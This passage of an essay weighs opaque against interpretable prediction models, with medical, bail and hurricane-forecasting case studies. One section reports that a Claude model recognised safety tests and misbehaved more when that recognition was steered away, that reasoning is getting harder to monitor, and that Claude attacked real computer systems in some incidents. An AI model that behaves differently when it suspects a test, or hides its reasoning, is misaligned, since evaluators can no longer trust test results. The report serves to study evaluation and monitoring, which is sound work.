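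Their example is radiotherapy for people in the last stage of cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital reserves it for the patients likely to live longest. To choose them, it uses a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the people it helped.

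Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with treatment and 20% without it. When the hospital treated everyone, the model's AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.71 because the survival gap between the two groups has widened.

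Van Amsterdam and colleagues analyse a model with a single yes-or-no feature, used in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. They prove that if a treatment never makes patients worse and the hospital gives it only to those with the best predicted outcomes, the AUC can't fall. When the hospital previously treated everyone, a rise in AUC means that the patients who lost the treatment are doing worse. This result holds regardless of the model's accuracy on earlier data, even data from other hospitals.

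A model can also appear to become less accurate because it is helping patients. If doctors start giving an effective drug to the people it identifies as being at high risk of a heart attack, those people will have fewer heart attacks than it predicted. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might then withdraw a model that was saving lives.

Calibration is a different measure of accuracy. A model is calibrated if, among the patients it gives a 40% chance, 40% have the outcome. Checking calibration would reveal the error in the radiotherapy model, which predicts 40% survival for a group that now survives at 20%. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has not changed outcomes for any patient group. Either the treatments stayed the same or they changed only where treatment has no effect. So a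 model that improves outcomes in that setting must become miscalibrated for some of the patients it helps.

This theory is deliberately simple, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave models with many features to later work. Doctors use some forecasts the way it describes. Scores for small cell lung cancer, for instance, are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that won't put anyone with a predicted chance of survival below 10% on a life-support machine that oxygenates the blood. If the technology later improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital will not find out, because it no longer uses the machine on them.

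Such a rule can hide information even when it changes no outcomes. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) calls a prophecy "operative" if it alters only how an outcome comes about, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway. The death seems to confirm the forecast, but nobody learns whether the forecast was right. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced. This should help if hospitals record which decisions the predictions may have influenced.

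Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a more reliable remedy: a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. This works equally well for opaque and readable models. Opacity did not cause the trouble in the radiotherapy example, since the whole model is one fact about a tumour.

### Bail and other public decisions

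Many public decisions also seem to depend on forecasts. American judges, for example, decide whether to jail defendants before trial partly according to how likely they are to commit a crime if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues report in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that using an algorithm's predictions could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, and also reduce the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) estimate that public money spent on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education had an infinite social return in every case, which they call a "free lunch". They see this as a reason for more research and careful evaluation, but not necessarily for wider use.

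A bail decision is only partly a forecast. Records show what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done if released. Judges may also care about more than crime, such as whether a defendant will lose a job. And a forecast that someone will miss a court date does not show whether jail, a reminder or a lift to the courthouse would be the best response, which is a causal question. Kleinberg and colleagues accept part of this, writing that the gains depend on being clear about which payoffs count and on unbiased estimates of what would have happened under other decisions.

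These objections apply more to some public uses of forecasts than to others. A city that uses predictions to choose which restaurants to inspect is close to the umbrella case, since the inspection can't change how dirty the kitchen already is. The objections are much stronger when officials must choose what to do for or to a person, because the person's future depends on that choice.

### Whether an opaque model can help people understand causes

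If many decisions require knowledge of causes, it matters whether scientists can learn about causes from a network whose workings they cannot follow. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022) argues that understanding is limited mostly by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent, rather than by the model's opacity.

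Sullivan draws a comparison with Thomas Schelling's famous model of racial segregation. Coins of two kinds sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, even though coins can stay where they are in the minority. People can learn from this without knowing which coin moved when, or which programming language was used to simulate it. But they do need evidence that such preferences about neighbours influence where real people live. Schelling's model had no such evidence at first, and researchers found only limited evidence many years later.

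The comparison is less helpful for deep networks than it looks, because nobody knows the rule a trained network follows, whereas with Schelling's coins only the details of running a known rule are hidden. Räz and Beisbart objected in an earlier reply that Sullivan's examples do not explain how things *actually* happen. One of the examples is Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from health records. It may use factors that cause a disease or merely accompany it, so a doctor who has only the prediction does not know why a particular patient is ill.

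In *Digging deeper with deep learning* (2025), Beisbart argues that to understand why something happened, a scientist must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct, accept it with good reason, and be able to reason with it, for example about what would happen if conditions were different. Beisbart then considers a scientist who has trained a network to forecast the weather and knows little else about it. The network's forecast amounts to an argument that the weather now is such and such, that later weather depends on it in the way the network computes, and so a storm will follow. This argument contains no law, cause or mechanism. There may be one in the network, but the scientist can't tell. A conventional weather simulation is also too complex to follow in detail, but its programmers built it on known laws of physics.

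Researchers have found a physical law inside a network at least once. The network was trained on the movements of the planets and had learned Newton's law of gravitation. But Beisbart sums up the case as "explanation in, explanation out", because the designers had built in Newton's second and third laws and a structure representing forces between pairs of bodies.

Beisbart accepts that scientists can learn about causes by running a model many times with different inputs. In one study, researchers trained a model on temperature records and ran it with and without the human influence on the climate. The model reproduced the observed warming only when they included that influence. This method is sensible and doesn't require anyone to understand the model's internals, but the inputs must include every important cause that varies along with the one the researchers change. Researchers can know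 that they do only if they already know a good deal about the causes.

The pneumonia data do not meet this condition. If someone gave the neural network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, it would probably predict a lower risk with asthma. They would have to know about intensive care, which was not among the inputs, to avoid concluding that asthma protects people.

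## The argument that testing can replace explanation

London thinks that the model in the asthma case forecast correctly and that the mistake lay in how people meant to use it. This view comes from a wider argument he published in 2019. He argues that where doctors know little about causes, they should trust a model because careful tests show that it works, whether or not anyone can explain it.

### From bridges to aspirin

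London starts with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge needs a certain beam because engineers know what loads the bridge will carry and how its materials behave, and can calculate the result within a small margin of error. Outsiders can then check the decision and see that it is not arbitrary. Critics of opaque models want medical software to meet the same standard. The computer scientist William Swartout wrote in 1983 that a program giving medical advice should be able to justify that advice with sound medical principles, as a human consultant would.

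That standard assumes that the expert has an engineer's knowledge of causes, and London argues that in medicine experts often lack it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and they are still uncertain how it works. Roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually had a theory of why they should work.

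Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. Another theory led doctors to give women with advanced breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, and that failed too. Researchers had to stop a trial of beta-carotene in people at high risk of lung cancer early because those who took it developed more cancer and died more often than the comparison group. London recalls Aristotle's remark that people with experience and no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory.

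Patients often differ from the people in clinical trials, so doctors have to judge how age or another illness changes a treatment's effect. London describes this judgement as a set of associations in "the neural network in the clinician's head", which nobody else can inspect and an equally qualified colleague might not share. A hospital can at least run a model on thousands of past cases, count its errors and improve it. Someone who rejects a more accurate model because it is opaque therefore accepts more wrong diagnoses, and may still rely on a doctor whose reasoning is also opaque. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something in return.

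This is a good argument against holding software to a standard that doctors do not meet. But different doctors make different mistakes, and a patient can ask for a second opinion. If 200 hospitals use the same model, it makes the same mistake in all of them, which is a reason to test it more thoroughly than anyone tests a doctor.

### London's conditions

London asks for thorough testing and argues that regulators should limit each model to the tasks for which its developers have shown it is accurate, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers should test the model on several data sets that reflect the variety of real hospitals, and look for circumstances in which it becomes inaccurate. Before hospitals adopt it, a prospective trial, which follows new patients instead of using old records, should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals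 should then keep auditing it as circumstances change.

The comparison with aspirin works only if developers meet these conditions. Trials of aspirin show that taking it relieves pain, whereas a study of a diagnostic network's accuracy shows only how often its outputs are correct. The equivalent of an aspirin trial would measure what happens to patients when their doctors use the network. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example, the model's AUC rose while more patients died. London's argument therefore does not support relying on a model that has only a high test score.

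The argument also applies only where the opaque model is more accurate, and Rudin disputes that this is common. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a 2025 review of 34 papers, argues that requiring explainability can never improve on the best possible model, because the requirement only removes candidates. This is mathematically true, but developers have to choose among the models they can train on limited data, and the best of those may be a readable one.

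### Why clinicians may prefer a model they can follow

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) accepts that the comparison with drugs is a powerful reply to anyone who would reject opaque models altogether. But it argues that a less accurate, interpretable model can be better for patients, because a diagnostic model affects patients only through what clinicians do with its output.

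Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews in which some medical practitioners wanted a program to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious regions for a pathologist to examine. A pathologist who uses a program this way may care more about why it marked a region than about a few points of accuracy.

Clinicians may also ignore a model they can't understand. Psychologists use "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. It is most common among experts, people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and people who find it opaque.

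An invented example shows how aversion could reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, an opaque model in 92% and a readable one in 88%. If doctors adopt the opaque model's answer in a random 40% of cases and use their own judgement in the rest, they will be right in 0.4 × 92 + 0.6 × 80 = 84.8% of cases. If they adopt the readable model's answer in 80% of cases, they will be right in 86.4%. They would do better with the opaque model only if they adopted its answer in more than 53% of cases. Hatherley and colleagues conclude that designers have a reason to build interpretable models even if clinicians' distrust is only a prejudice, and that a blanket preference for accuracy may itself be a lethal prejudice.

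The result depends entirely on how often doctors follow each model, and they do not always avoid opaque ones. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians followed a biased model readily enough that their accuracy fell by 11 points. Some of the evidence that people avoid opaque models comes from settings far from medicine. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which people avoided a joke recommender they found opaque, even though they knew it outperformed humans.

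London already asks for a prospective trial, which would show how doctors respond to a particular model. Hatherley and colleagues' objection is a good one against choosing whichever model gets the best test score, but it doesn't defeat London's full position. They also note that there was little evidence at the time that even the most accurate medical models improved patients' health, which is a strong reason to insist on a trial.

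### What patients can ask for

Some philosophers think that patients are entitled to reasons even when the reasons would not improve their health. The 34 papers in the 2025 review are divided on this, with no trend towards agreement. London's supporters judge a model by its reliability. Others follow the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who proposed adding explicability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice).

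One argument for this entitlement is that patients cannot give informed consent to a treatment unless they know which facts about them led to the recommendation. The review replies that consent has never required so much. It cites estimates that up to two in three patients have some symptom their doctors cannot explain biologically, and doctors reach some diagnoses only by ruling out everything else. This reply is convincing but incomplete. Someone deciding whether to have an operation mainly needs to know its risks and how often it helps people like them. They cannot learn this from an overall accuracy figure, because a model can be accurate on average but poor for patients of their age or with their other illnesses.

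Appeals are a harder case for London. A patient whom a hospital refuses a scarce treatment may want to show that the decision used a wrong fact or an unfair criterion, and they can't do that with a figure for the model's accuracy. The review accepts that fairness rules out opaque models that make such decisions by themselves. It does not object to an opaque model that advises a doctor, because the patient can ask the doctor for reasons. But this works only if the doctor has reasons apart from the model's advice. A doctor who follows the model almost every time can do little more than guess why the model gave that answer.

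### Drugs, and models that fail at the next hospital

Test results from one hospital are also weaker evidence about the next for an opaque model than for a drug with an unknown mechanism. An aspirin tablet has the same composition in every hospital, and the people who take it share most of their biology. The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues studied could use traces of the hospital itself, which change when a hospital buys new scanners.

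The review replies that doctors can compare their patient with the people in a model's training data, just as they would with the people in a drug trial. This helps with age or ethnicity, but it would not reveal a difference between scanners. The review also points out that an explainable model can fail at a new hospital too, which is true. (It rejects one popular defence of opaque models, that doctors rely on MRI scanners without understanding them, because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics.)

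London's conditions suggest a better answer, which is to test the model wherever hospitals use it and to keep testing. But this can require many patients. Suppose a model detects 90% of cases of a disease, and a hospital wants an 80% chance of noticing if the model detects only 80% of cases there. By a standard calculation, the hospital needs about 85 confirmed cases. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, it must follow about 8,500 patients, including those the model cleared, because the missed cases are among them. A small hospital could take years to do this, and might have to start again after a software update.

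A person who can read the model may notice in an afternoon that it depends on a corner marker. Readability can therefore expose some faults before a hospital has enough cases to measure them, a practical benefit that London's argument tends to understate. Readability can't replace measurement, because a model can also be wrong in ways that look sensible.

Drugs with unknown mechanisms may also be dangerous in combination with other drugs. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for answers people obtain without understanding them. Nussberger and colleagues apply the idea to a hospital that uses one model to diagnose patients and another to decide who receives a scarce treatment. Each model might pass its own trial even if the first makes most of its errors on patients whom the second ranks too low. A hospital with ten models has 45 possible pairs and is unlikely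 to run a trial of each.

### What people choose when accuracy and explanation conflict

London assumes that patients care more about whether a model works than about why. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* with two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, England. Each had 18 members of the public, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and debating. The jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and a criminal justice case in which they debated whether AI could predict reoffending. For each use they chose one of three systems. The most accurate was better than human experts but gave no explanation, the next matched the experts and gave a partial explanation, and the least accurate was worse than the experts but explained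 its decisions fully.

| Votes out of 36 | Full explanation, below expert accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | No explanation, above expert accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors gave sensible reasons for the difference. In the medical cases, accuracy could save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. A rejected job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time, and many jurors doubted that any job had a single best candidate anyway. They also worried more about biased data in recruitment and criminal justice than in medicine.

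One juror compared a kidney match to a lottery win, since the winner does not need to know the order in which the balls came up. The comparison fits less well for patients who did not get the kidney, who are the most likely to want an explanation. The witnesses may also have influenced the votes. In the medical cases they included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for stroke survivors, while the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were people who might use the systems rather than be assessed by them.

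Doctors may see this differently. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI. But the physicians did not have to choose between explainability and accuracy, and answers can depend heavily on whether the question includes that trade-off.

In seven studies with 2,475 participants, Nussberger and colleagues found that people wanted explanations when these involved no trade-off. The average rating of their importance across a range of uses was 3.70 out of 5 in a representative American sample and 3.68 in a British one. Ratings were higher when the stakes were high or when the AI was allocating something scarce. They hardly depended on the model's accuracy, and were still above the midpoint for a model that was right 90% of the time.

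The researchers then gave people a slider with a completely accurate but unexplainable AI at one end and a completely explainable but inaccurate one at the other. Participants leaned towards accuracy, and leaned further when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce, the same conditions that had made them value explanations most. In the largest study, with 1,344 people, the average position was −0.32, where 0 meant indifference and negative numbers meant a preference for accuracy. That is about a quarter of the standard deviation of the answers, so opinions varied widely, and the effects of stakes and scarcity were very small. The instructions may also have contributed to the preference for accuracy by defining an accurate AI as one that makes fewer mistakes.

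These results support London on what patients value, at least in Britain and the United States. They do not support using the same rule for hiring or criminal justice, but London's argument is limited to fields where people know little about causes. In both projects, the researchers told people how accurate each system was, whereas a real patient has to rely on a hospital's evidence that a model's accuracy will hold for them. The researchers did not test how much people would value an explanation when that evidence was in doubt.

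### Models without a fixed task

London's conditions suit a network that does one thing, such as finding signs of disease in photographs of the retina. A general-purpose language model responds to whatever people type. A doctor might use the same model to summarize a patient's history, suggest a dose and draft a letter to an insurer, and would learn little about the doses from a trial of the summaries. A hospital can keep the model's version and instructions fixed and test that combination on one task. London's argument applies to that use about as well as it does to the retina network, but not to the model as most people use it.

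Tests are also informative only if a model behaves the same way in use as it did in testing. Unlike a drug in a trial, a language model can pick up signs of a test from the text it receives. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct, but in over 80% of them its output mentioned that the scenario might be a test.

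Researchers then looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent this suspicion. Some were simply the difference between the activations for a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real scenario. Steering the model away from these directions made it mention tests less often. With some directions, it also misbehaved in up to 8–9% of scenarios, though the rate was between 0 and 5% in most settings. Steering along random directions had neither effect.

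If the model had behaved the same way in tests and in use, 100 tests without misconduct would have shown with 95% confidence that its rate of misconduct in such scenarios was below about 3%. The highest rate under steering was nearly three times that. According to Henry, Anthropic thought that signs of a test mostly made the model's principles more salient, and did not think the model was scheming. The steered model also did no worse than its predecessor, whose rate was about 11%. Even on this interpretation, the original score of zero described the model's behaviour in situations that looked like tests, and users need to know how it behaves in other situations.

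Counting how often a model mentions a test will miss cases where it treats a situation as a test without saying so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one language model to describe another's activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. The researchers used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the activations indicated that the model was treating a situation as a test, although its output did not mention one. The training rewards descriptions that allow accurate rebuilding, which does not guarantee that they are true, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

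Testers can also read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble that its final answer does not show, but this method is becoming less reliable. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models do more of their work in activations that never become text, outside tests can miss more of what matters.

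### Two laboratories change their aims

Two leading research teams at AI companies have moved away from trying to explain their models completely. The Google DeepMind team announced its change in December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", partly because the ambitious work had made disappointing progress. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models acting in complex environments and producing long chains of reasoning. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, summed up Nanda's view by calling the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

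Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that the team's main aim used to be to fully understand how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has prioritized research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now looks for misconduct that a model's written reasoning does not reveal, and investigates the causes of incidents, including some in which Claude attacked real computer systems. Other researchers still pursue fuller explanations, and Cammarata's case for readable neurons came out ten months after DeepMind's announcement. But people deciding whether to use a general-purpose model today cannot count on a complete explanation arriving soon.

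Both teams still look inside models, but DeepMind's team now judges its methods much as London would judge a diagnostic network. It sets a task with a measurable result, such as finding a goal that other researchers have deliberately trained into a model, or predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. It tries the simplest methods first and develops new ones only if those fail. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda used the Claude Sonnet experiment as an example, because simple steering had worked better there than more complex methods. Nanda also told 80,000 Hours that the field needs a range of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe, and praised linear probes as boring but effective.

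For general-purpose models, partial explanations can make testing more informative. For example, testers could use a probe that detected when a model was treating a situation as a test to decide which good results to discount. They would need to validate the probe on cases where they knew whether the model had recognized a test. Such cases are easy to find when the model's output mentions the test, but testers most need the probe when the output does not mention it, and then they have no certain answer to check the probe against.

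## How opaque models have performed in use

Few medical models have had the kind of trial London asks for, which compares patients' outcomes with those under standard care. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviewed research on clinicians who use AI and concluded that prospective studies of models already in use seem to be uncommon. The best evidence comes from a few narrow tasks, such as finding cancers in images. Outside medicine, the performance of hurricane forecasting is unusually well documented because a public agency scores every forecast.

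### Breast screening in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial tested whether software could identify the mammograms that need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes Transpara as a convolutional network. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Because a radiologist read every mammogram, the trial tested the network and radiologist together.

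The results came out in stages, starting with an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women in 2023:

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, interim | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, full trial | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who were cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

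The interim difference was not quite statistically significant, but the difference in the full trial was (ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51). The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

Finding more cancers is not always good for patients, since some would never have caused symptoms. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* that the rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. They had set out to show that it was no more than 20% higher, and they succeeded. Lund University announced in *AI support in breast cancer screening* that there were fewer interval cancers, which is true of the women in the trial, but the difference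 could easily be due to chance.

The trial calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even harmless ones. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The other extra cancers might have appeared at a later screening, or never. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, takes the extra cancers as a sign of real benefit because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but a harmless cancer could also fit that description. The trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

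Even so, radiologists in the MASAI trial did little more than half the usual reading and missed at most slightly more cancers, possibly fewer. This is strong evidence for using an opaque model in this way, but it covers only one version of one program in one country. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described MASAI as the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. When researchers ran versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same past mammograms, the older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. The newer version is probably better, but a clinic that installs it is using a model the trial did not test.

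### Cameras for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking it. Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year.

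In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested software that detects diabetic eye disease. The trial included 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The researchers froze the software before the trial and gave staff four hours of training. They compared its results with a specialist center's grading of more detailed images of the same eyes, taken by expert photographers. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system flagged 173 of them. Its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5%. It flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease.

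An almost identical system had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory. The drop probably has several causes, including poorer photographs and a stricter comparison, since the Wisconsin graders saw more than twice as much of the retina as the system did. Another 40 people had no complete grading from Wisconsin. If the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

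IDx-DR is only partly opaque. Its designers built separate detectors for the kinds of damage that eye doctors recognize, such as hemorrhages, and another algorithm combines their outputs. A doctor can therefore know which kinds of damage count towards a diagnosis, though most of the detectors are deep networks.

The system's main advantage is that it can examine many patients who would otherwise go without. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye tests, according to Abràmoff and colleagues, or as few as 20%, according to The Ophthalmologist. If 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, and only half of all patients visit an eye doctor who never makes a mistake, the doctor will find about 100 cases. A system that tests everyone in primary care will flag about 174 of the 200 cases, along with 74 healthy people. More patients will get treatment with the system as long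 as at least 58% of those it correctly flags see a specialist.

Later studies have therefore looked at what patients do next. Leong, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*, studied 3,745 adults at Johns Hopkins Medicine who had been referred by either a clinician or the AI system. Patients at risk were more likely to reach eye care by the AI route, but patients were not randomly assigned to a route. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a 2025 meta-analysis, also found better attendance after AI screening. In a randomized trial described in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, AI screening raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. These are real benefits, but attendance does not measure whether patients keep their sight,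 which is what they care about.

A system that detects one disease can miss other problems that a person might notice. In the 2018 trial, the system did not flag 13 of the 26 people who had deposits under the retina or wasting of the layer beneath it, or 6 of the 11 with a possible sign of glaucoma. It was not designed to detect these problems, but a patient who receives an all-clear may not realize that.

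*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician also removes a source of feedback. When the system wrongly clears someone, nobody may find out for a year or more. The manufacturer reports that over 1,000 clinics have the system, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. The manufacturer also accepts legal liability for the diagnoses by contract, which gives it a good reason to look for errors, but this arrangement is exceptional.

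### Google DeepMind's hurricane model

Conventional weather models solve the physical equations that govern the atmosphere, using supercomputers. AI models learn from past weather instead. DeMaria (2024), in *Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts*, tested several early AI models on tropical cyclones from 2023. They predicted a storm's track about as well as the best conventional models, but their forecasts of its strength were worse than a simple estimate based on the storm's current state and the behavior of past storms.

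Google DeepMind trained its cyclone forecasting model on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and the records of almost 5,000 storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, the model's three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts for both track and strength, according to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026). The model uses grid squares 28 kilometres across, although forecasters had thought that predicting strength required a very fine grid. Google DeepMind cannot fully explain how the model does so well at that resolution and calls it an open research question.

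The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in 2025. It issues a forecast every six hours for each active storm, covering up to five days ahead, and after the season it compares every forecast with where the storm went. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that in 2025 DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate than the official Atlantic track forecasts up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific it was more accurate from two to five days ahead, in a year when the official forecasts set records for accuracy. The comparison excludes the first few storms, which occurred before the model was available.

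The gap has since widened. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that through September 6, 2026, the model's track forecasts were up to 30% better than the official ones at five days. The two were about equally accurate in forecasting strength, and a method that blends several models and corrects their usual errors did better than either. In October, Hurricane Isaias came ashore in the Florida Panhandle. According to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, DeepMind's model had predicted this from the start, while conventional models had predicted landfall in Louisiana.

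The official forecasters see the model's output before they issue their own forecast, so this was not quite a contest between people and a machine. On average, their track forecasts would have been more accurate if they had copied the model. Part of the difference is deliberate. Lowry explains that forecasters change their predictions gradually, giving up some accuracy so that officials planning an evacuation do not get a new forecast every six hours. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell changed erratically, although their average error was much lower than anyone else's. Dan Brown of the hurricane center says in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs and that specialists have to decide which to believe.

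### Why hurricanes suit an opaque model

The hurricane center issued 538 forecasts for the two oceans in 2025, most of them with predictions for several times. Each prediction could be checked against the weather within five days, so faults show up quickly. The AI model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts predicted storms' tracks well in 2025 but their strength very badly, and the measured errors were enough to show that it needed fixing. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) describe a repair in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*. Lowry says the repair cut the error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms.

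A forecast also has no effect on the storm, unlike the predictions in van Amsterdam and colleagues' radiotherapy example, so a forecast error is simply an error. (Whether to evacuate a city is still partly a causal question, which no track forecast can settle.)

Forecasters can also compare the model's predictions with those of physics-based models and with measurements from aircraft flying into the storm. If DeepMind's model predicts a hurricane path that no physics-based model does, they know to examine the forecast more closely. This check is not fully independent because, as Brown notes, the AI models trained on a baseline from physics-based models. The same physical laws also govern the atmosphere in every season, although a warming climate may produce storms unlike those in the records.

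The most dangerous events provide much less feedback. In 2025, Atlantic storms strengthened very rapidly only 23 times. A model could have a very low average error for years and still be unreliable in a situation that arises once a decade. This is the best reason to keep the physical models and the specialists, even when they are less accurate on average.

### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

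Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works best when it starts early. Epic, which makes software for hospital records, sold a model that warned staff when a patient seemed to be developing it. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model when Wong and colleagues did the first independent evaluation in 2021, using 38,455 hospital stays. Sánchez reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and that only 12% of its alerts were correct.

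These percentages imply that about 66 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model flagged 22 of them and missed 44, and it also flagged about 159 patients who did not have sepsis.

The Epic model was a regression, and it was opaque because the company kept the formula secret, so it is not evidence against deep networks in particular. Publishing the formula might have helped, since outsiders could have questioned some of the inputs. But nobody could have learned from the weights alone that the model would miss two thirds of cases. Wong and colleagues discovered that by counting the cases it missed.

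Any large hospital could have done the same. At the rate above, a hospital with 20,000 stays a year would see about 1,300 cases of sepsis. Comparing alerts with diagnoses for a few weeks would have shown that something was badly wrong, even allowing for alerts that changed a patient's treatment. Clinicians did not notice because each saw alerts for one patient at a time. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School had already said in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* that people should worry more about the error rates of such programs over time than about whether they are black boxes.

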